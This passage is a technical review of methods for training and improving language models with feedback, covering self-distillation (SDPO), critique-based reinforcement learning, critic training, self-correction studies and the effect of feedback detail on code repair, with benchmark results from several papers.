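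The feedback in this experiment came from running the code, not from a judge, and consisted of error messages and failed tests. For a crash, the message might give the type of error, the line and the input that caused it. Such feedback can be unhelpful, but it doesn't describe a crash that never happened, as a critique might. The model was also trained and evaluated on the same problems, with half of the tests available during training. The scores therefore show how well it learned to solve these problems, and are weak evidence of how well it would solve new ones.

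Hübotter and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from assigning credit to single tokens. They averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so every token got the same credit, as in GRPO. This still beat GRPO, so some of the gain came from the extra information in the self-teacher's prompt. Computing a separate advantage for each position improved the result, and computing advantages for 100 candidate tokens per position improved it further.

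They also varied the contents of the self-teacher's prompt, in shorter training runs:

| Added to the question | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Program output | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original answer | 44.5% |

Training with program output alone did not reach GRPO's 41.2%, though GRPO trained for longer. Most of the advantage over GRPO therefore depended on combining the output with a correct solution, which is available only when another attempt has succeeded. Including the original answer worsened the results because the self-teacher then tended to stay close to it.

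Program output can help even before any attempt has succeeded. In another experiment, the researchers used SDPO to train the model on one very hard problem at a time. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a model that kept the earlier feedback in its prompt. On 78% of the hard problems they studied, the self-teacher never produced a correct answer at the start. So feedback can improve the probabilities of individual tokens even when the model can't yet use it to write a full solution.

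SDPO needs a model that can make some use of feedback in its prompt. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing SDPO and GRPO advantages worked better than SDPO alone for the smallest Qwen3 model, but slightly worse for the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Learning from critiques by another model

In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO with critiques written by GPT-4o, which also wrote the critiques for every other method that used them. They trained two models on 4,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the average score on eight test sets, five in mathematics and three in science and general reasoning. The models received no critiques during the tests.

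| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| GRPO, no critiques | 39.6 | 61.2 |
| SDPO | 38.8 | 61.5 |
| Predicting the critique | 39.1 | 62.8 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8 | 63.7 |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 | 68.4 |

SDPO did slightly worse than GRPO with one model and slightly better with the other. Its results also depended on the quality of the critic. Qwen3-4B trained with SDPO scored 57.9 with critiques from the small Qwen3-1.7B, 60.1 with critiques from its own untrained version, 60.8 with GPT-4o-mini and 61.5 with GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o's critiques brought it level with GRPO, which needs no critic. With Qwen3-1.7B as the critic, Critique-GRPO also fell below GRPO, to 58.2, while MulFeRL still reached 61.3.

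These results come from the developers of MulFeRL, who ran the competing methods themselves. The experiment also differs from the LiveCodeBench one in both subject and feedback source, so it does not prove that model-written critiques caused SDPO's weaker results. They could plausibly have done so, because SDPO moves the student towards the self-teacher whether or not the feedback is true. If a critique wrongly claimed that the range should start at 0, it could make the correct `1` less likely, and nothing in the loss would correct this. Hübotter and colleagues themselves warn that a model may be unable to learn from misleading feedback.

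### Learning from whole revised answers

Critique-GRPO adds a check by having the model write a revised answer with the critique in its prompt, then training on the rewards of both the first attempts and the revisions. If a false critique leads to a wrong revision, that revision earns a low reward. Credit assignment is coarser, though, because the reward again applies to the revision as a whole.

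Song and colleagues developed a similar method in February 2026. The critic was Qwen3-235B, and the learner was the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Rewarding the learner for good first and second attempts did little to improve the first attempts, because the learner could rely on the critique when it revised. They therefore trained the learner to produce the revised answer from the original question alone.

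Song and colleagues calculate each revision's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the first attempts from the revision's reward. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and after the critiques all eight revisions are right. Each revision then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. If training subtracted the average reward of the revisions instead, every advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the learner would gain nothing from the critiques that worked best.

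A second difficulty is that the model wrote the revision with a critique that it will not have later. An exact correction would multiply the advantage by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with it. Over a long answer, this ratio can become extreme. If each of 500 tokens is just 1% less likely without the critique, the ratio is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the revision hardly affects training. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and worked better without the correction, even though omitting it introduces some bias.

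They tried another method as well, in which the learner predicts the critique of its own answer as an extra task alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This gives a training signal on every token of the critique and avoids having to decide which tokens of the answer deserve blame. The table shows the share of problems that the learner solved on its first attempt, without critiques:

| Training | Knights and Knaves | MATH500 |
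|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| Revised answers | 80.2% | 54.8% |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 56.7% |

The gains were very large on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, and modest on MATH500, a set of competition math problems. Training on revised answers worked less well when the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence that indicated only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques contributed to the gains. They did not test the methods on code.

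MulFeRL asks for a critique only when all eight attempts at a question fail, a case where GRPO provides no training signal. The critic summarizes the main fault and lists steps for fixing it, and the model then makes eight new attempts. There are at most two such rounds. If some of the new attempts are right, the model learns from the contrast between right and wrong ones. If all are right, it learns to prefer them to the failed attempts of the previous round. If all are still wrong, the critique doesn't change the weights.

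This may explain why MulFeRL held up better than the other methods when the critic was weak. The extra attempts also produced much of its gain. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 24.0% to 16.0%. The extra attempts slow each training step, especially early on, when the model fails more often.

### Steps and tokens in long repair sessions

The answers so far were single texts, but a coding agent works in a long session, reading files, editing them, running tools and deciding when to stop. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of assigning credit in such sessions. The agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repaired C and C++ projects that failed to compile. The median project had 1,339 source files, but the median reference repair added or removed only three lines.

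A session earned 0 if the code still didn't compile, 0.5 if it compiled but the repair was wrong, and 1 if the repair was right. There were no tests to run, so another model, Kimi-K2.5, judged whether a repair was right by comparing it with the reference. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 360 of 400 repairs that compiled.

For finer credit, Kimi-K2.5 also read the whole session and gave each step a score from 0 to 1. A step scored well if it moved the repair in the right direction or produced new information, and badly if it repeated earlier work, such as opening the same file again. These scores do not change the session's reward. They only divide the credit among its steps:

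weight of a step = its score / average score in the session

For example, if two steps of equal length score 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and their weights are 1.5 and 0.5. When the session's advantage is negative, the method reverses the weights to 0.5 and 1.5, so that the lower-scoring step receives most of the penalty. The method applies weights only to sessions whose final code compiled.

Li, Su and colleagues continued training one partly trained model with and without the step scores. On 400 repair tasks kept out of training, accuracy was 0.53 with the scores and 0.48 without. The average session was also shorter, at 17.0 steps instead of 23.5. The choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a difference this large (p ≈ 0.006), but the calculation does not cover variation between training runs. The scorer could see the reference repair, which a critic of new code would not have.

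The researchers then tried token-level distillation from the same starting point. The self-teacher's prompt contained a hint about the repair strategy, which another model had derived from the reference repair. In one version, the agent worked without the hint and the self-teacher scored its tokens, much as in SDPO. In the other, the agent worked with the hint and was then trained to work without it. The two versions reached accuracies of about 0.36 and 0.35, far below the 0.48 of the model that continued with GRPO.

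Li, Su and colleagues attribute this failure to spreading the signal over all tokens when a repair's success depends on only a few decisions: which edit to make, when to compile and when to finish. Most of the tokens are file paths, command formats and explanations. Many of these hardly affect the result, so the signal applies mostly to tokens that matter little.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A session has 10,000 ordinary tokens, on each of which the student and self-teacher differ by 0.005, and five decisive tokens, on each of which they differ by 2. The differences add up to 50 for the ordinary tokens and 10 for the decisive ones. The SDPO-like version subtracted 0.02 times the total difference from the session's reward, so the ordinary tokens would reduce the reward by 1.0 and the decisive ones by 0.2. A session with half as many ordinary tokens would lose 0.5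 less, which equals the reward for a correct repair once the code compiles.

The two versions failed in different ways. In the SDPO-like version, the agent's choices became almost fixed, its edits succeeded about 60% of the time instead of 81%, and it had trouble ending its sessions properly. In the other version, the agent still edited fairly well but stopped too early, after about 12 steps instead of 21. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that it had picked up the hints' language about summarizing and submitting work without learning when a repair was complete.

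These two versions are only partly comparable to SDPO, however, which keeps a separate advantage for every token. Both versions summed the token differences and subtracted the total from the session's reward. GRPO then gave every token in the session the same advantage, so most of the fine-grained information never reached the update. The researchers also tried putting the differences directly into the tokens' advantages, but that training run soon broke down. They describe only one such run, at a single strength, so a gentler or better stabilized version might still work. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for step scores in long sessions than against token-level credit in general.

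### Weaknesses of self-distillation

Even in short answers, the self-teacher can reward the wrong tokens. Shen and colleagues worked out what its advantages measure. They assume that the model's probabilities with and without feedback fit together as parts of a single probability distribution, which training does not guarantee. Bayes' rule then gives:

advantage of a token = log P(feedback | question, answer up to and including the token) − log P(feedback | question, answer before the token)

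When these advantages are added up over the answer, the terms in the middle cancel:

sum of advantages = log P(feedback | question, whole answer) − log P(feedback | question)

A token receives credit for making the feedback more predictable. Because the feedback may include a correct solution, tokens that do this often also help solve the problem, but not always. In one programming example, `import` and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as words that described the algorithm.

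To correct this, Shen and colleagues recompute each token's probability with the same answer and feedback but an unrelated question in the prompt. They then subtract a tenth of the logarithm of that probability from the token's advantage. Suppose the feedback raises the probability of two tokens from 0.60 to 0.90, giving each an advantage of 0.41. The first is part of a stock phrase and would also have a probability of 0.90 under the unrelated question, so its advantage becomes 0.42. The second is specific to this problem and would have a probability of 0.01, so its advantage rises to 0.87.

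On LiveCodeBench v6, the correction raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.8% and added about 1% to the training time. Subtracting half of the logarithm instead of a tenth made the results worse. On a test of choosing the right tool call, uncorrected SDPO scored below GRPO with both models (68.0 against 69.7, and 61.5 against 64.4). The correction raised SDPO's scores to 70.4 and 67.4, but each figure is uncertain by about ten points, so the tool results are weak evidence either way.

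Self-distillation can also become unstable when the self-teacher relies too much on the model's own text. Shen and colleagues had the model reason in writing before answering and varied what the self-teacher received. When the self-teacher received this reasoning but no correct solution, accuracy reached 57.1% after 35 training steps and then fell to 26.7%. Training was stable when it received a correct solution without the reasoning. They suspect that the self-teacher was amplifying its own errors. Critiques that a model writes about its own answers may carry a similar risk without outside correction.

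The self-teacher may also stop being useful as the student improves. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, point out that SDPO never trains the self-teacher to interpret feedback. Its weights change only because it is the same model as the student. Once the student has learned the easy corrections, adding the feedback changes its probabilities less, so it has less to learn from.

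Their method therefore trains the self-teacher too. Using answers already known to be right or wrong, it adjusts the self-teacher so that, with the feedback in the prompt, the sum of the token advantages is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The student then learns from the improved self-teacher as in SDPO. Unlike plain SDPO, this ties the token signal to a checked result. The method did better than GRPO and earlier forms of self-distillation on science questions and code. Self-distillation tends to collapse on difficult mathematics and when training starts from a model without instruction training. The method delayed that collapse, but reinforcement learning from results alone still worked best in the end.

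One possible reason is that self-distillation shortens the model's reasoning. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers to science and tool-use questions were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and usually more accurate. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model wrote 764 tokens and chose the right one. The extra text was mostly repetition. But *MulFeRL*, citing Kim and colleagues (2026), raises the concern that imitating a self-teacher also removes expressions of doubt and self-correction that a model needs for harder problems. A self-teacher with the solution in its prompt is unlikely to express doubt, so the student may learn to sound equally certain without having the solution.

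## Do general critiques and revision suggestions lead to better second attempts?

Critiquing and revising an answer often works no better than spending the same compute on several fresh attempts and picking one. Critiques from models without special training tend to leave wrong answers wrong and sometimes make right ones wrong. Critics trained on whether the revision succeeds do better, though their developers have mostly compared them with a single attempt. General revision suggestions have produced their largest gains on medical and scientific questions, where the judge could read the marking scheme.

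### The loop and its competitor

In a critique-and-revise loop, the judge critiques an answer, the generator revises it, and the judge critiques the new version. The loop can continue until the judge accepts the answer or a fixed number of rounds have passed. Self-Refine, a well-known method from 2023, uses one model as both generator and judge. With three rounds, it calls the model seven times, once for the first answer and twice in each round.

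A revision can repair a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of right answers that revision spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then:

accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

The second attempt is more accurate than the first only if c/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the generator's accuracy on the first attempt, b is the rate at which the loop spoils right answers, and c is the rate at which it repairs wrong ones. If the generator is right 50% of the time, the loop helps when c is greater than b. At 90%, c has to be more than nine times b, so a judge that raises needless objections does more harm to a good generator than to a poor one.

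Even a real gain over the first answer does not prove that the critique was worth the extra model calls. Seven calls could instead produce seven independent answers. If the answers are short, such as numbers, a script can pick the most common one, which is called majority voting or self-consistency. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so choosing among programs requires running them or using a judge. A fair comparison tests the loop against this kind of sampling with equal compute.

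### Models that criticize themselves

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the early published gains from self-correction depended on an answer key. A script compared each answer with the key and stopped the revisions once the answer was right, which sets b to zero. The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with at most two revisions.

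| Model | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Revisions with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |

Without the answer key, every model became less accurate after revision. GPT-3.5 kept most of its answers, but the changes it made were more likely to turn a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one revision. Huang and colleagues suggest that being asked to review its answer pushed the model towards another option, since the wrong options often looked relevant. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the request. After one revision, Llama-2 scored 58.0% on GSM8K when asked to verify its answer, compared with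 43.5% when asked for serious problems. None of the prompts they tried raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

They found another misleading gain in a writing task with set constraints. The feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had, so self-correction partly consisted of giving the model instructions it had lacked. In their rerun with the original prompts, scores rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after self-correction. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

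Debate between copies of a model was less accurate than majority voting with the same number of responses. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that read and responded to each other's solutions reached 83.0% with nine responses in total, while majority voting over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) made the equal-compute comparison more exact by counting every token a method generated, including its critiques, and comparing the method with majority voting at the same average number of tokens. It tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, each on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500.

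| Model and test | One answer | Self-Refine, three rounds | Majority voting at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single answer, though it generated about five to six times as many tokens. Its accuracy was lower than voting's by a statistically significant margin in three settings, including both with the largest model, even after a correction for multiple comparisons.

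Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, a method in which the model decides whether its answer needs another attempt. The smallest model marked all its answers correct, although more than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. Its false acceptance rate was therefore 100%, and it never retried. When he forced the models to reflect and retry, the 7B model scored 63.3% on MATH-500, compared with 73.5% for voting with the same amount of compute.

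In a third test, each model wrote eight answers to a question and chose the best, while a script picked the most common answer from the same eight. The script's picks were more accurate by 5 to 17 percentage points with the two smaller models, but by only 1 to 2 points with the 7B model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The accuracy lost by letting the model choose thus shrank with model size, but the accuracy lost through revision did not. All three models are very small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with much larger ones.

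*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including some of the strongest of 2025, on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it satisfies all of them. In the unguided version, the model had up to four chances to improve its answer and could stop early. In the guided version, the model was told after each attempt which checklist items it had failed.

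| Model | First answer | After unguided revisions | After guided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The stronger models no longer got worse when they revised without help, but they gained only about two points. They used correct advice very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reached 75.8% when it received the whole checklist, even without being told which items it had failed. It therefore had much more trouble knowing what a complete answer required than making the changes. Tyen and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 when they gave PaLM 2 the location of its mistakes.

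The guided scores are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how much feedback would normally help, because the feedback came from the same checklist that decided the score. For the function that should return 1 to n, it would be like telling the generator that the output must include n. A judge without the checklist has to discover this requirement itself. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the checklist items, models fixed most of those but still struggled with the other half.

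### Separate judges in the JETTS benchmark

A separate judge might notice what the generator overlooks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (April 2025) with JETTS, a benchmark that measures how much a judge improves a generator's final answers. They tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained specifically to evaluate text, and eight generators of similar sizes. The problems came from eight datasets in mathematics, programming and instruction following, such as writing a text in a required format.

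Each judge could help in up to three ways:

- In reranking, the generator writes ten answers and the judge picks one, usually by comparing them in pairs.
- In step-by-step search, the judge reads ten unfinished answers, one line at a time, and keeps the best five. The generator continues each of these in two ways, and the judge chooses again. This task covers only mathematics and code.
- In revision, the judge scores and criticizes one answer, and the generator revises it up to nine times. The judge then picks from all the versions.

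The baseline is the greedy answer, which the generator produces by always taking the most probable next token. For the first two tasks, Zhou and colleagues measure how much of the possible gain over this baseline the judge achieves:

helpfulness = (score with the judge − greedy score) / (best possible score − greedy score)

A perfect judge gets 1, and a negative value means that the greedy answer would have been better. Revision has no natural best possible score, because a critique can lead to answers that the generator would never have written otherwise. For this task they use the effective improvement ratio, the smaller of two quotients:

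effective improvement ratio = min(score after revision / reranking score, score after revision / greedy score)

Suppose the greedy answers score 60, the judge's picks from ten independent answers score 66, and its picks after revision score 63. The ratio is the smaller of 63/66 ≈ 0.95 and 63/60 = 1.05, so it is 0.95. Revision improved on the greedy answers, but less than having the same judge choose among independent answers. The ratio exceeds 1 only when revision beats both alternatives. The comparison caps the number of answers at ten but does not match token counts exactly.

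Six of the ten judges could write critiques of single answers:

| Judge | Revision (ratio) | Reranking (helpfulness) | Step-by-step search (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis 8B | 0.996 | −0.149 | −0.021 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 0.976 | −0.107 | −0.100 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | 0.966 | −0.079 | −0.083 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.951 | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.943 | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.941 | 0.035 | 0.001 |

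No judge's ratio exceeded 1.0. The ratio is a poor guide to which judge gave the best critiques, though, because the baseline is higher for judges that are better at choosing among fresh answers. SFR-Judge 70B chose well, so the revisions based on its critiques were compared with the answers it had chosen. Themis chose badly, so its revisions mainly had to match the greedy answer, which they would do even if they changed nothing.

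Code was the hardest subject for the judges. In reranking, most of them picked programs that did worse than the greedy one, and larger judges were no more helpful than smaller ones. In step-by-step search on code, only the large judges had positive helpfulness, and the gain was statistically significant only for Skywork-Critic 70B. In mathematics, larger judges helped more, but none reliably beat majority voting.

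The loops were often short because the generator could reply that no revision was needed. Llama-3.1-8B revised more than the other generators, but in the end the judge most often picked the original answer.

Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found two main faults in the critiques. Some judges gave wrong answers high scores for being easy to follow. Such a judge might praise `list(range(1, n))` as short and readable, which would give the generator no reason to add the missing number. Other judges criticized minor style issues in fully correct answers, which led the generator to make pointless changes and sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the formula above, the first fault keeps c low and the second raises b.

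All ten judges in JETTS date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models, which also find faulty reasoning steps much more often. The results therefore cannot show how well today's judges would do. The comparison between revising an answer and picking the best of several is still useful, because better judges also pick better, so revision would overtake picking only if it improved faster.

### Critics trained on the success of the revision

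The JETTS judges were trained to evaluate answers, but their training didn't require their critiques to be useful to a generator. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, February 2025) describes a method for training a critic to write useful critiques, called CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). The critic outputs an analysis of the program's strengths and weaknesses, suggestions for improvement, and a verdict.

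Training has two stages. In the first, a model writes critiques with the help of test results, such as the error message and the failed test. The critic then learns to produce the same critiques without seeing those results. In the second stage, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and a generator with fixed weights revises the program once for each critique. A critique earns 1 if the new program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. As in GRPO, the critic's advantage depends on the other critiques in the group:

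advantage of a critique = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight critiques lead to a passing program, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful critiques get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. Nobody has to judge whether a critique is well written or even accurate. The generator never changes, so any improvement has to come from the critic.

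Both the critic and the generator started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The table shows results after one revision on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. Each figure is a percentage of all programs, so each pass rate equals the original 7.88% plus the percentage that the revision fixed minus the percentage that it broke.

| Feedback | Programs that pass | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
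|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Critique by the untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critique by GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| Critique after the first training stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critique by CTRL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Critique by the untrained model, with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |

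Much of the improvement came from breaking fewer correct programs. GPT-4o's critiques fixed slightly more programs than CTRL's but broke more than twice as many. Only 7.88% of the first programs were correct, and CTRL broke 0.85% of all programs, or about 11% of the correct ones. The untrained critic broke 23% of the correct programs, and the critic after the first stage broke 38%, so learning to imitate well-informed critiques was evidently not enough. CTRL also matched the pass rate of the untrained critic with test results, even though CTRL could not run the program when it wrote its critiques.

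With up to five rounds, the pass rate rose to 16.24%, while the share of right programs made wrong was still 0.85%. Five rounds with the untrained critic gave a pass rate of 9.21%. CTRL also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it had trained with. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and 25.45% after five.

The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder improved from 77.83% to 78.84% after one revision. On LiveCodeBench it improved from 30.54% to 33.21%, but the share of programs that exceeded the time limit also rose, from 10.5% to 16.6%. With GPT-4o as the generator, the LiveCodeBench score was higher with the untrained model's critiques (35.36%) than with CTRL's (33.39%).

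These results compare revision with a single attempt, so they do not show whether the critiques were worth the extra compute. Xie and colleagues compare revision with repeated independent attempts in a simulation where each fresh attempt succeeds 10% of the time. They assume that a weak critic preserves 70% of correct programs and repairs 15% of wrong ones per round, and that a strong critic preserves 90% and repairs 30%. Revision with either critic beats independent attempts in the simulation. In the first round on CodeContests, however, CTRL's measured rates were about 89% of correct programs preserved, close to the rate assumed for the strong critic, and only about 5% of wrong ones repaired, a third of the rate assumed for the weak critic.

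A repair rate of 5% could still be better than starting over. Problems that the generator fails on its first attempt are harder than average, so a second independent attempt at them would succeed less than 7.88% of the time. Settling the question would require comparing six independent programs, with a judge choosing among them, to one program followed by five rounds of CTRL.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, June 2025) scores critiques by the revisions they lead to, including on tasks that may lack the clear measure of success that tests provide for programs. Its method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), covers conversation, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. For each first answer, the critic writes four critiques, and the generator writes five revisions for each critique. A judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, compares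 every revision with the first answer in both orders. A critique's utility is the share of these comparisons that its revisions win, with a tie counted as half.

RCO then adjusts the critic's probabilities towards this target:

new probability of a critique / old probability = exp(utility / β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(utility / β) over the critiques, and β controls how far the critic may move from its starting point. If β is 0.5, a critique with a utility of 0.8 becomes about 2.2 times as probable relative to one with a utility of 0.4. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

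For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained other critics on a judge's direct preference between two critiques, without using the revisions. The table gives the results for code, where GPT-4 compared each revised answer with the original. A score of 50 means the revisions won as often as they lost.

| Starting model of the critic | Untrained | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained on revisions (RCO) |
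|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 59.7 | 62.1 | 72.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 61.1 | 69.2 | 70.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1 | 70.5 | 78.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 63.1 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| UltraCM-13B | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.3 |

RCO was ahead in every row, though by less than a point for LLaMA-2-13B. With LLaMA-3-8B, training on preferred critiques led to worse revisions than no training, so the critiques a judge prefers do not always lead to better revisions. Generators scored 65.8 when they revised their own code without a separate critic, which was higher than their scores with four of the five untrained critics.

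RCO still depends on the judge's preferences. If the judge prefers wrong answers that read well, as some did in JETTS, the critic is rewarded for suggesting cosmetic changes. Yu and colleagues reduce this worry by also running revised programs against tests and comparing mathematical answers with known ones. RCO again did better than both the untrained critics and those trained on preferred critiques. Like the CTRL experiments, these do not compare revision with several fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

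### Broad advice on medical and scientific questions

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested revision and selection on the same questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026). The study is mainly about using judges in training, but one part leaves the generators' weights unchanged. Two small generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, and GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B served as judges. Each question has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer.

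The judge reads the question, the answer and the rubric, then picks one to three broad aspects to improve from a fixed list of eight, such as checking factual claims, covering every part of the request, and filling in missing reasoning. In a separate call, without the rubric, the judge turns these aspects into concrete feedback on the answer. The generator then revises its answer once, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades the result against the rubric.

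Average scores rose by 1.1 to 22.8 points on a 100-point scale in all eight combinations of generator, judge and subject. Qwen3-30B-A3B's advice helped more than GPT-OSS-20B's in every matched comparison. When the judges instead picked the best of several independent answers, the average gain was 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 points with 40.

A single revision needs two answers from the generator and two calls to the judge, while picking from four answers needs four of each and picking from 40 needs 40 of each. The largest gain from a single revision was more than the average gain from picking among 40 answers, with a twentieth of the calls, but the smallest was much less than the average gain from picking among four. Because this compares a range with averages, it does not show that revision is better for a particular generator. The calls also differ in length.

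A plausible reason for revision's advantage here is that feedback can add new information, while picking can only find the best answer the generator wrote. Both judges are considerably larger than the generators, so they may have supplied facts that the generators lacked. A model that criticizes itself has no such extra knowledge.

The judges also had the rubric when they chose which aspects to improve and when they picked among answers. Zhang and colleagues kept the rubric's wording out of the feedback, but choosing "cover all parts" over "check the facts" still hints at how the answer will be graded. A judge of new code has no rubric unless someone writes one.

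Finally, the scoring gives partial credit. If an answer about a medicine omits a side effect, adding one sentence raises its score even if other errors remain. Broad advice to be more complete suits such questions well. A program usually has to pass every test to count as correct, so a revision earns nothing if it fixes only one of two bugs or fixes one but introduces another.

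## How much detail should feedback give when a model repairs code?

Self-Refine tested this question early, in 2023, by asking a model to make programs run faster and varying only the feedback. Specific feedback named a change, such as not repeating a calculation inside a loop, while generic feedback just asked for better efficiency. The model improved 27.5% of the programs with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 24.8% with none. Detail mattered far more when the task was to rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment, where the scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0.

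Later experiments on code repair found larger differences, but the amount of detail explains few of them. Correct information about the fault or how to fix it can raise the repair rate by ten percentage points or more. Exact line numbers and longer explanations have added little, and detailed advice from a critic that wasn't given the solution has done worse than telling the model only that the code is wrong.

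### Three possible reasons for a gain

Suppose a generator repairs a function that should return the integers from 1 to n more often when told "Replace `range(1, n)` with `range(1, n + 1)`" than when told "The code is wrong". The first message may help because it is more detailed, or because it contains more correct information, which detailed messages don't always do. It may also help because the critic saw the reference solution and leaked part of it.

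A critic that has seen the reference solution can leak the answer in its feedback. A judge of new code has no reference solution, so an experiment with such a critic probably overstates how much a judge would help in practice. Feedback can also leak the answer by quoting the tests that decide the score.

An experiment can separate these reasons only if it changes one and holds the other two fixed. Few experiments do this completely, but some comparisons come close.

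### A critic with and without the solution

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 572 faulty Python programs with six kinds of feedback. Some programs were short exercises from HumanEval, and others came from CoderEval, where a function may depend on the project around it. The faults in both groups were either planted or came from a model's failed attempts. The remaining 178 programs had real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, each fixed within a single function.

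The table shows the share of programs repaired in one attempt, averaged over the five models. The overall average weights the three sets equally.

| Feedback | Average | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal ("The code is wrong. Please fix it.") | 53.1% | 79.6% | 36.1% | 43.5% |
| Warnings from a code checker | 49.2% | 81.4% | 31.2% | 34.9% |
| Test results | 57.9% | 85.9% | 40.4% | 47.6% |
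| Model critique, written without the solution | 48.8% | 72.1% | 30.9% | 43.4% |
| Model critique, written with the solution | 62.9% | 89.0% | 41.1% | 58.4% |
| Mixture | 63.6% | 90.7% | 43.7% | 56.4% |

The most informative comparison is between the two sets of critiques written by GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Both were free-text suggestions, but the model was given the correct solution for only one set. The critiques written without the solution were less useful than the minimal message for all five generators. Access to the solution improved the critiques by 14.1 points, so detail alone cannot explain why the expert-style critiques succeeded.

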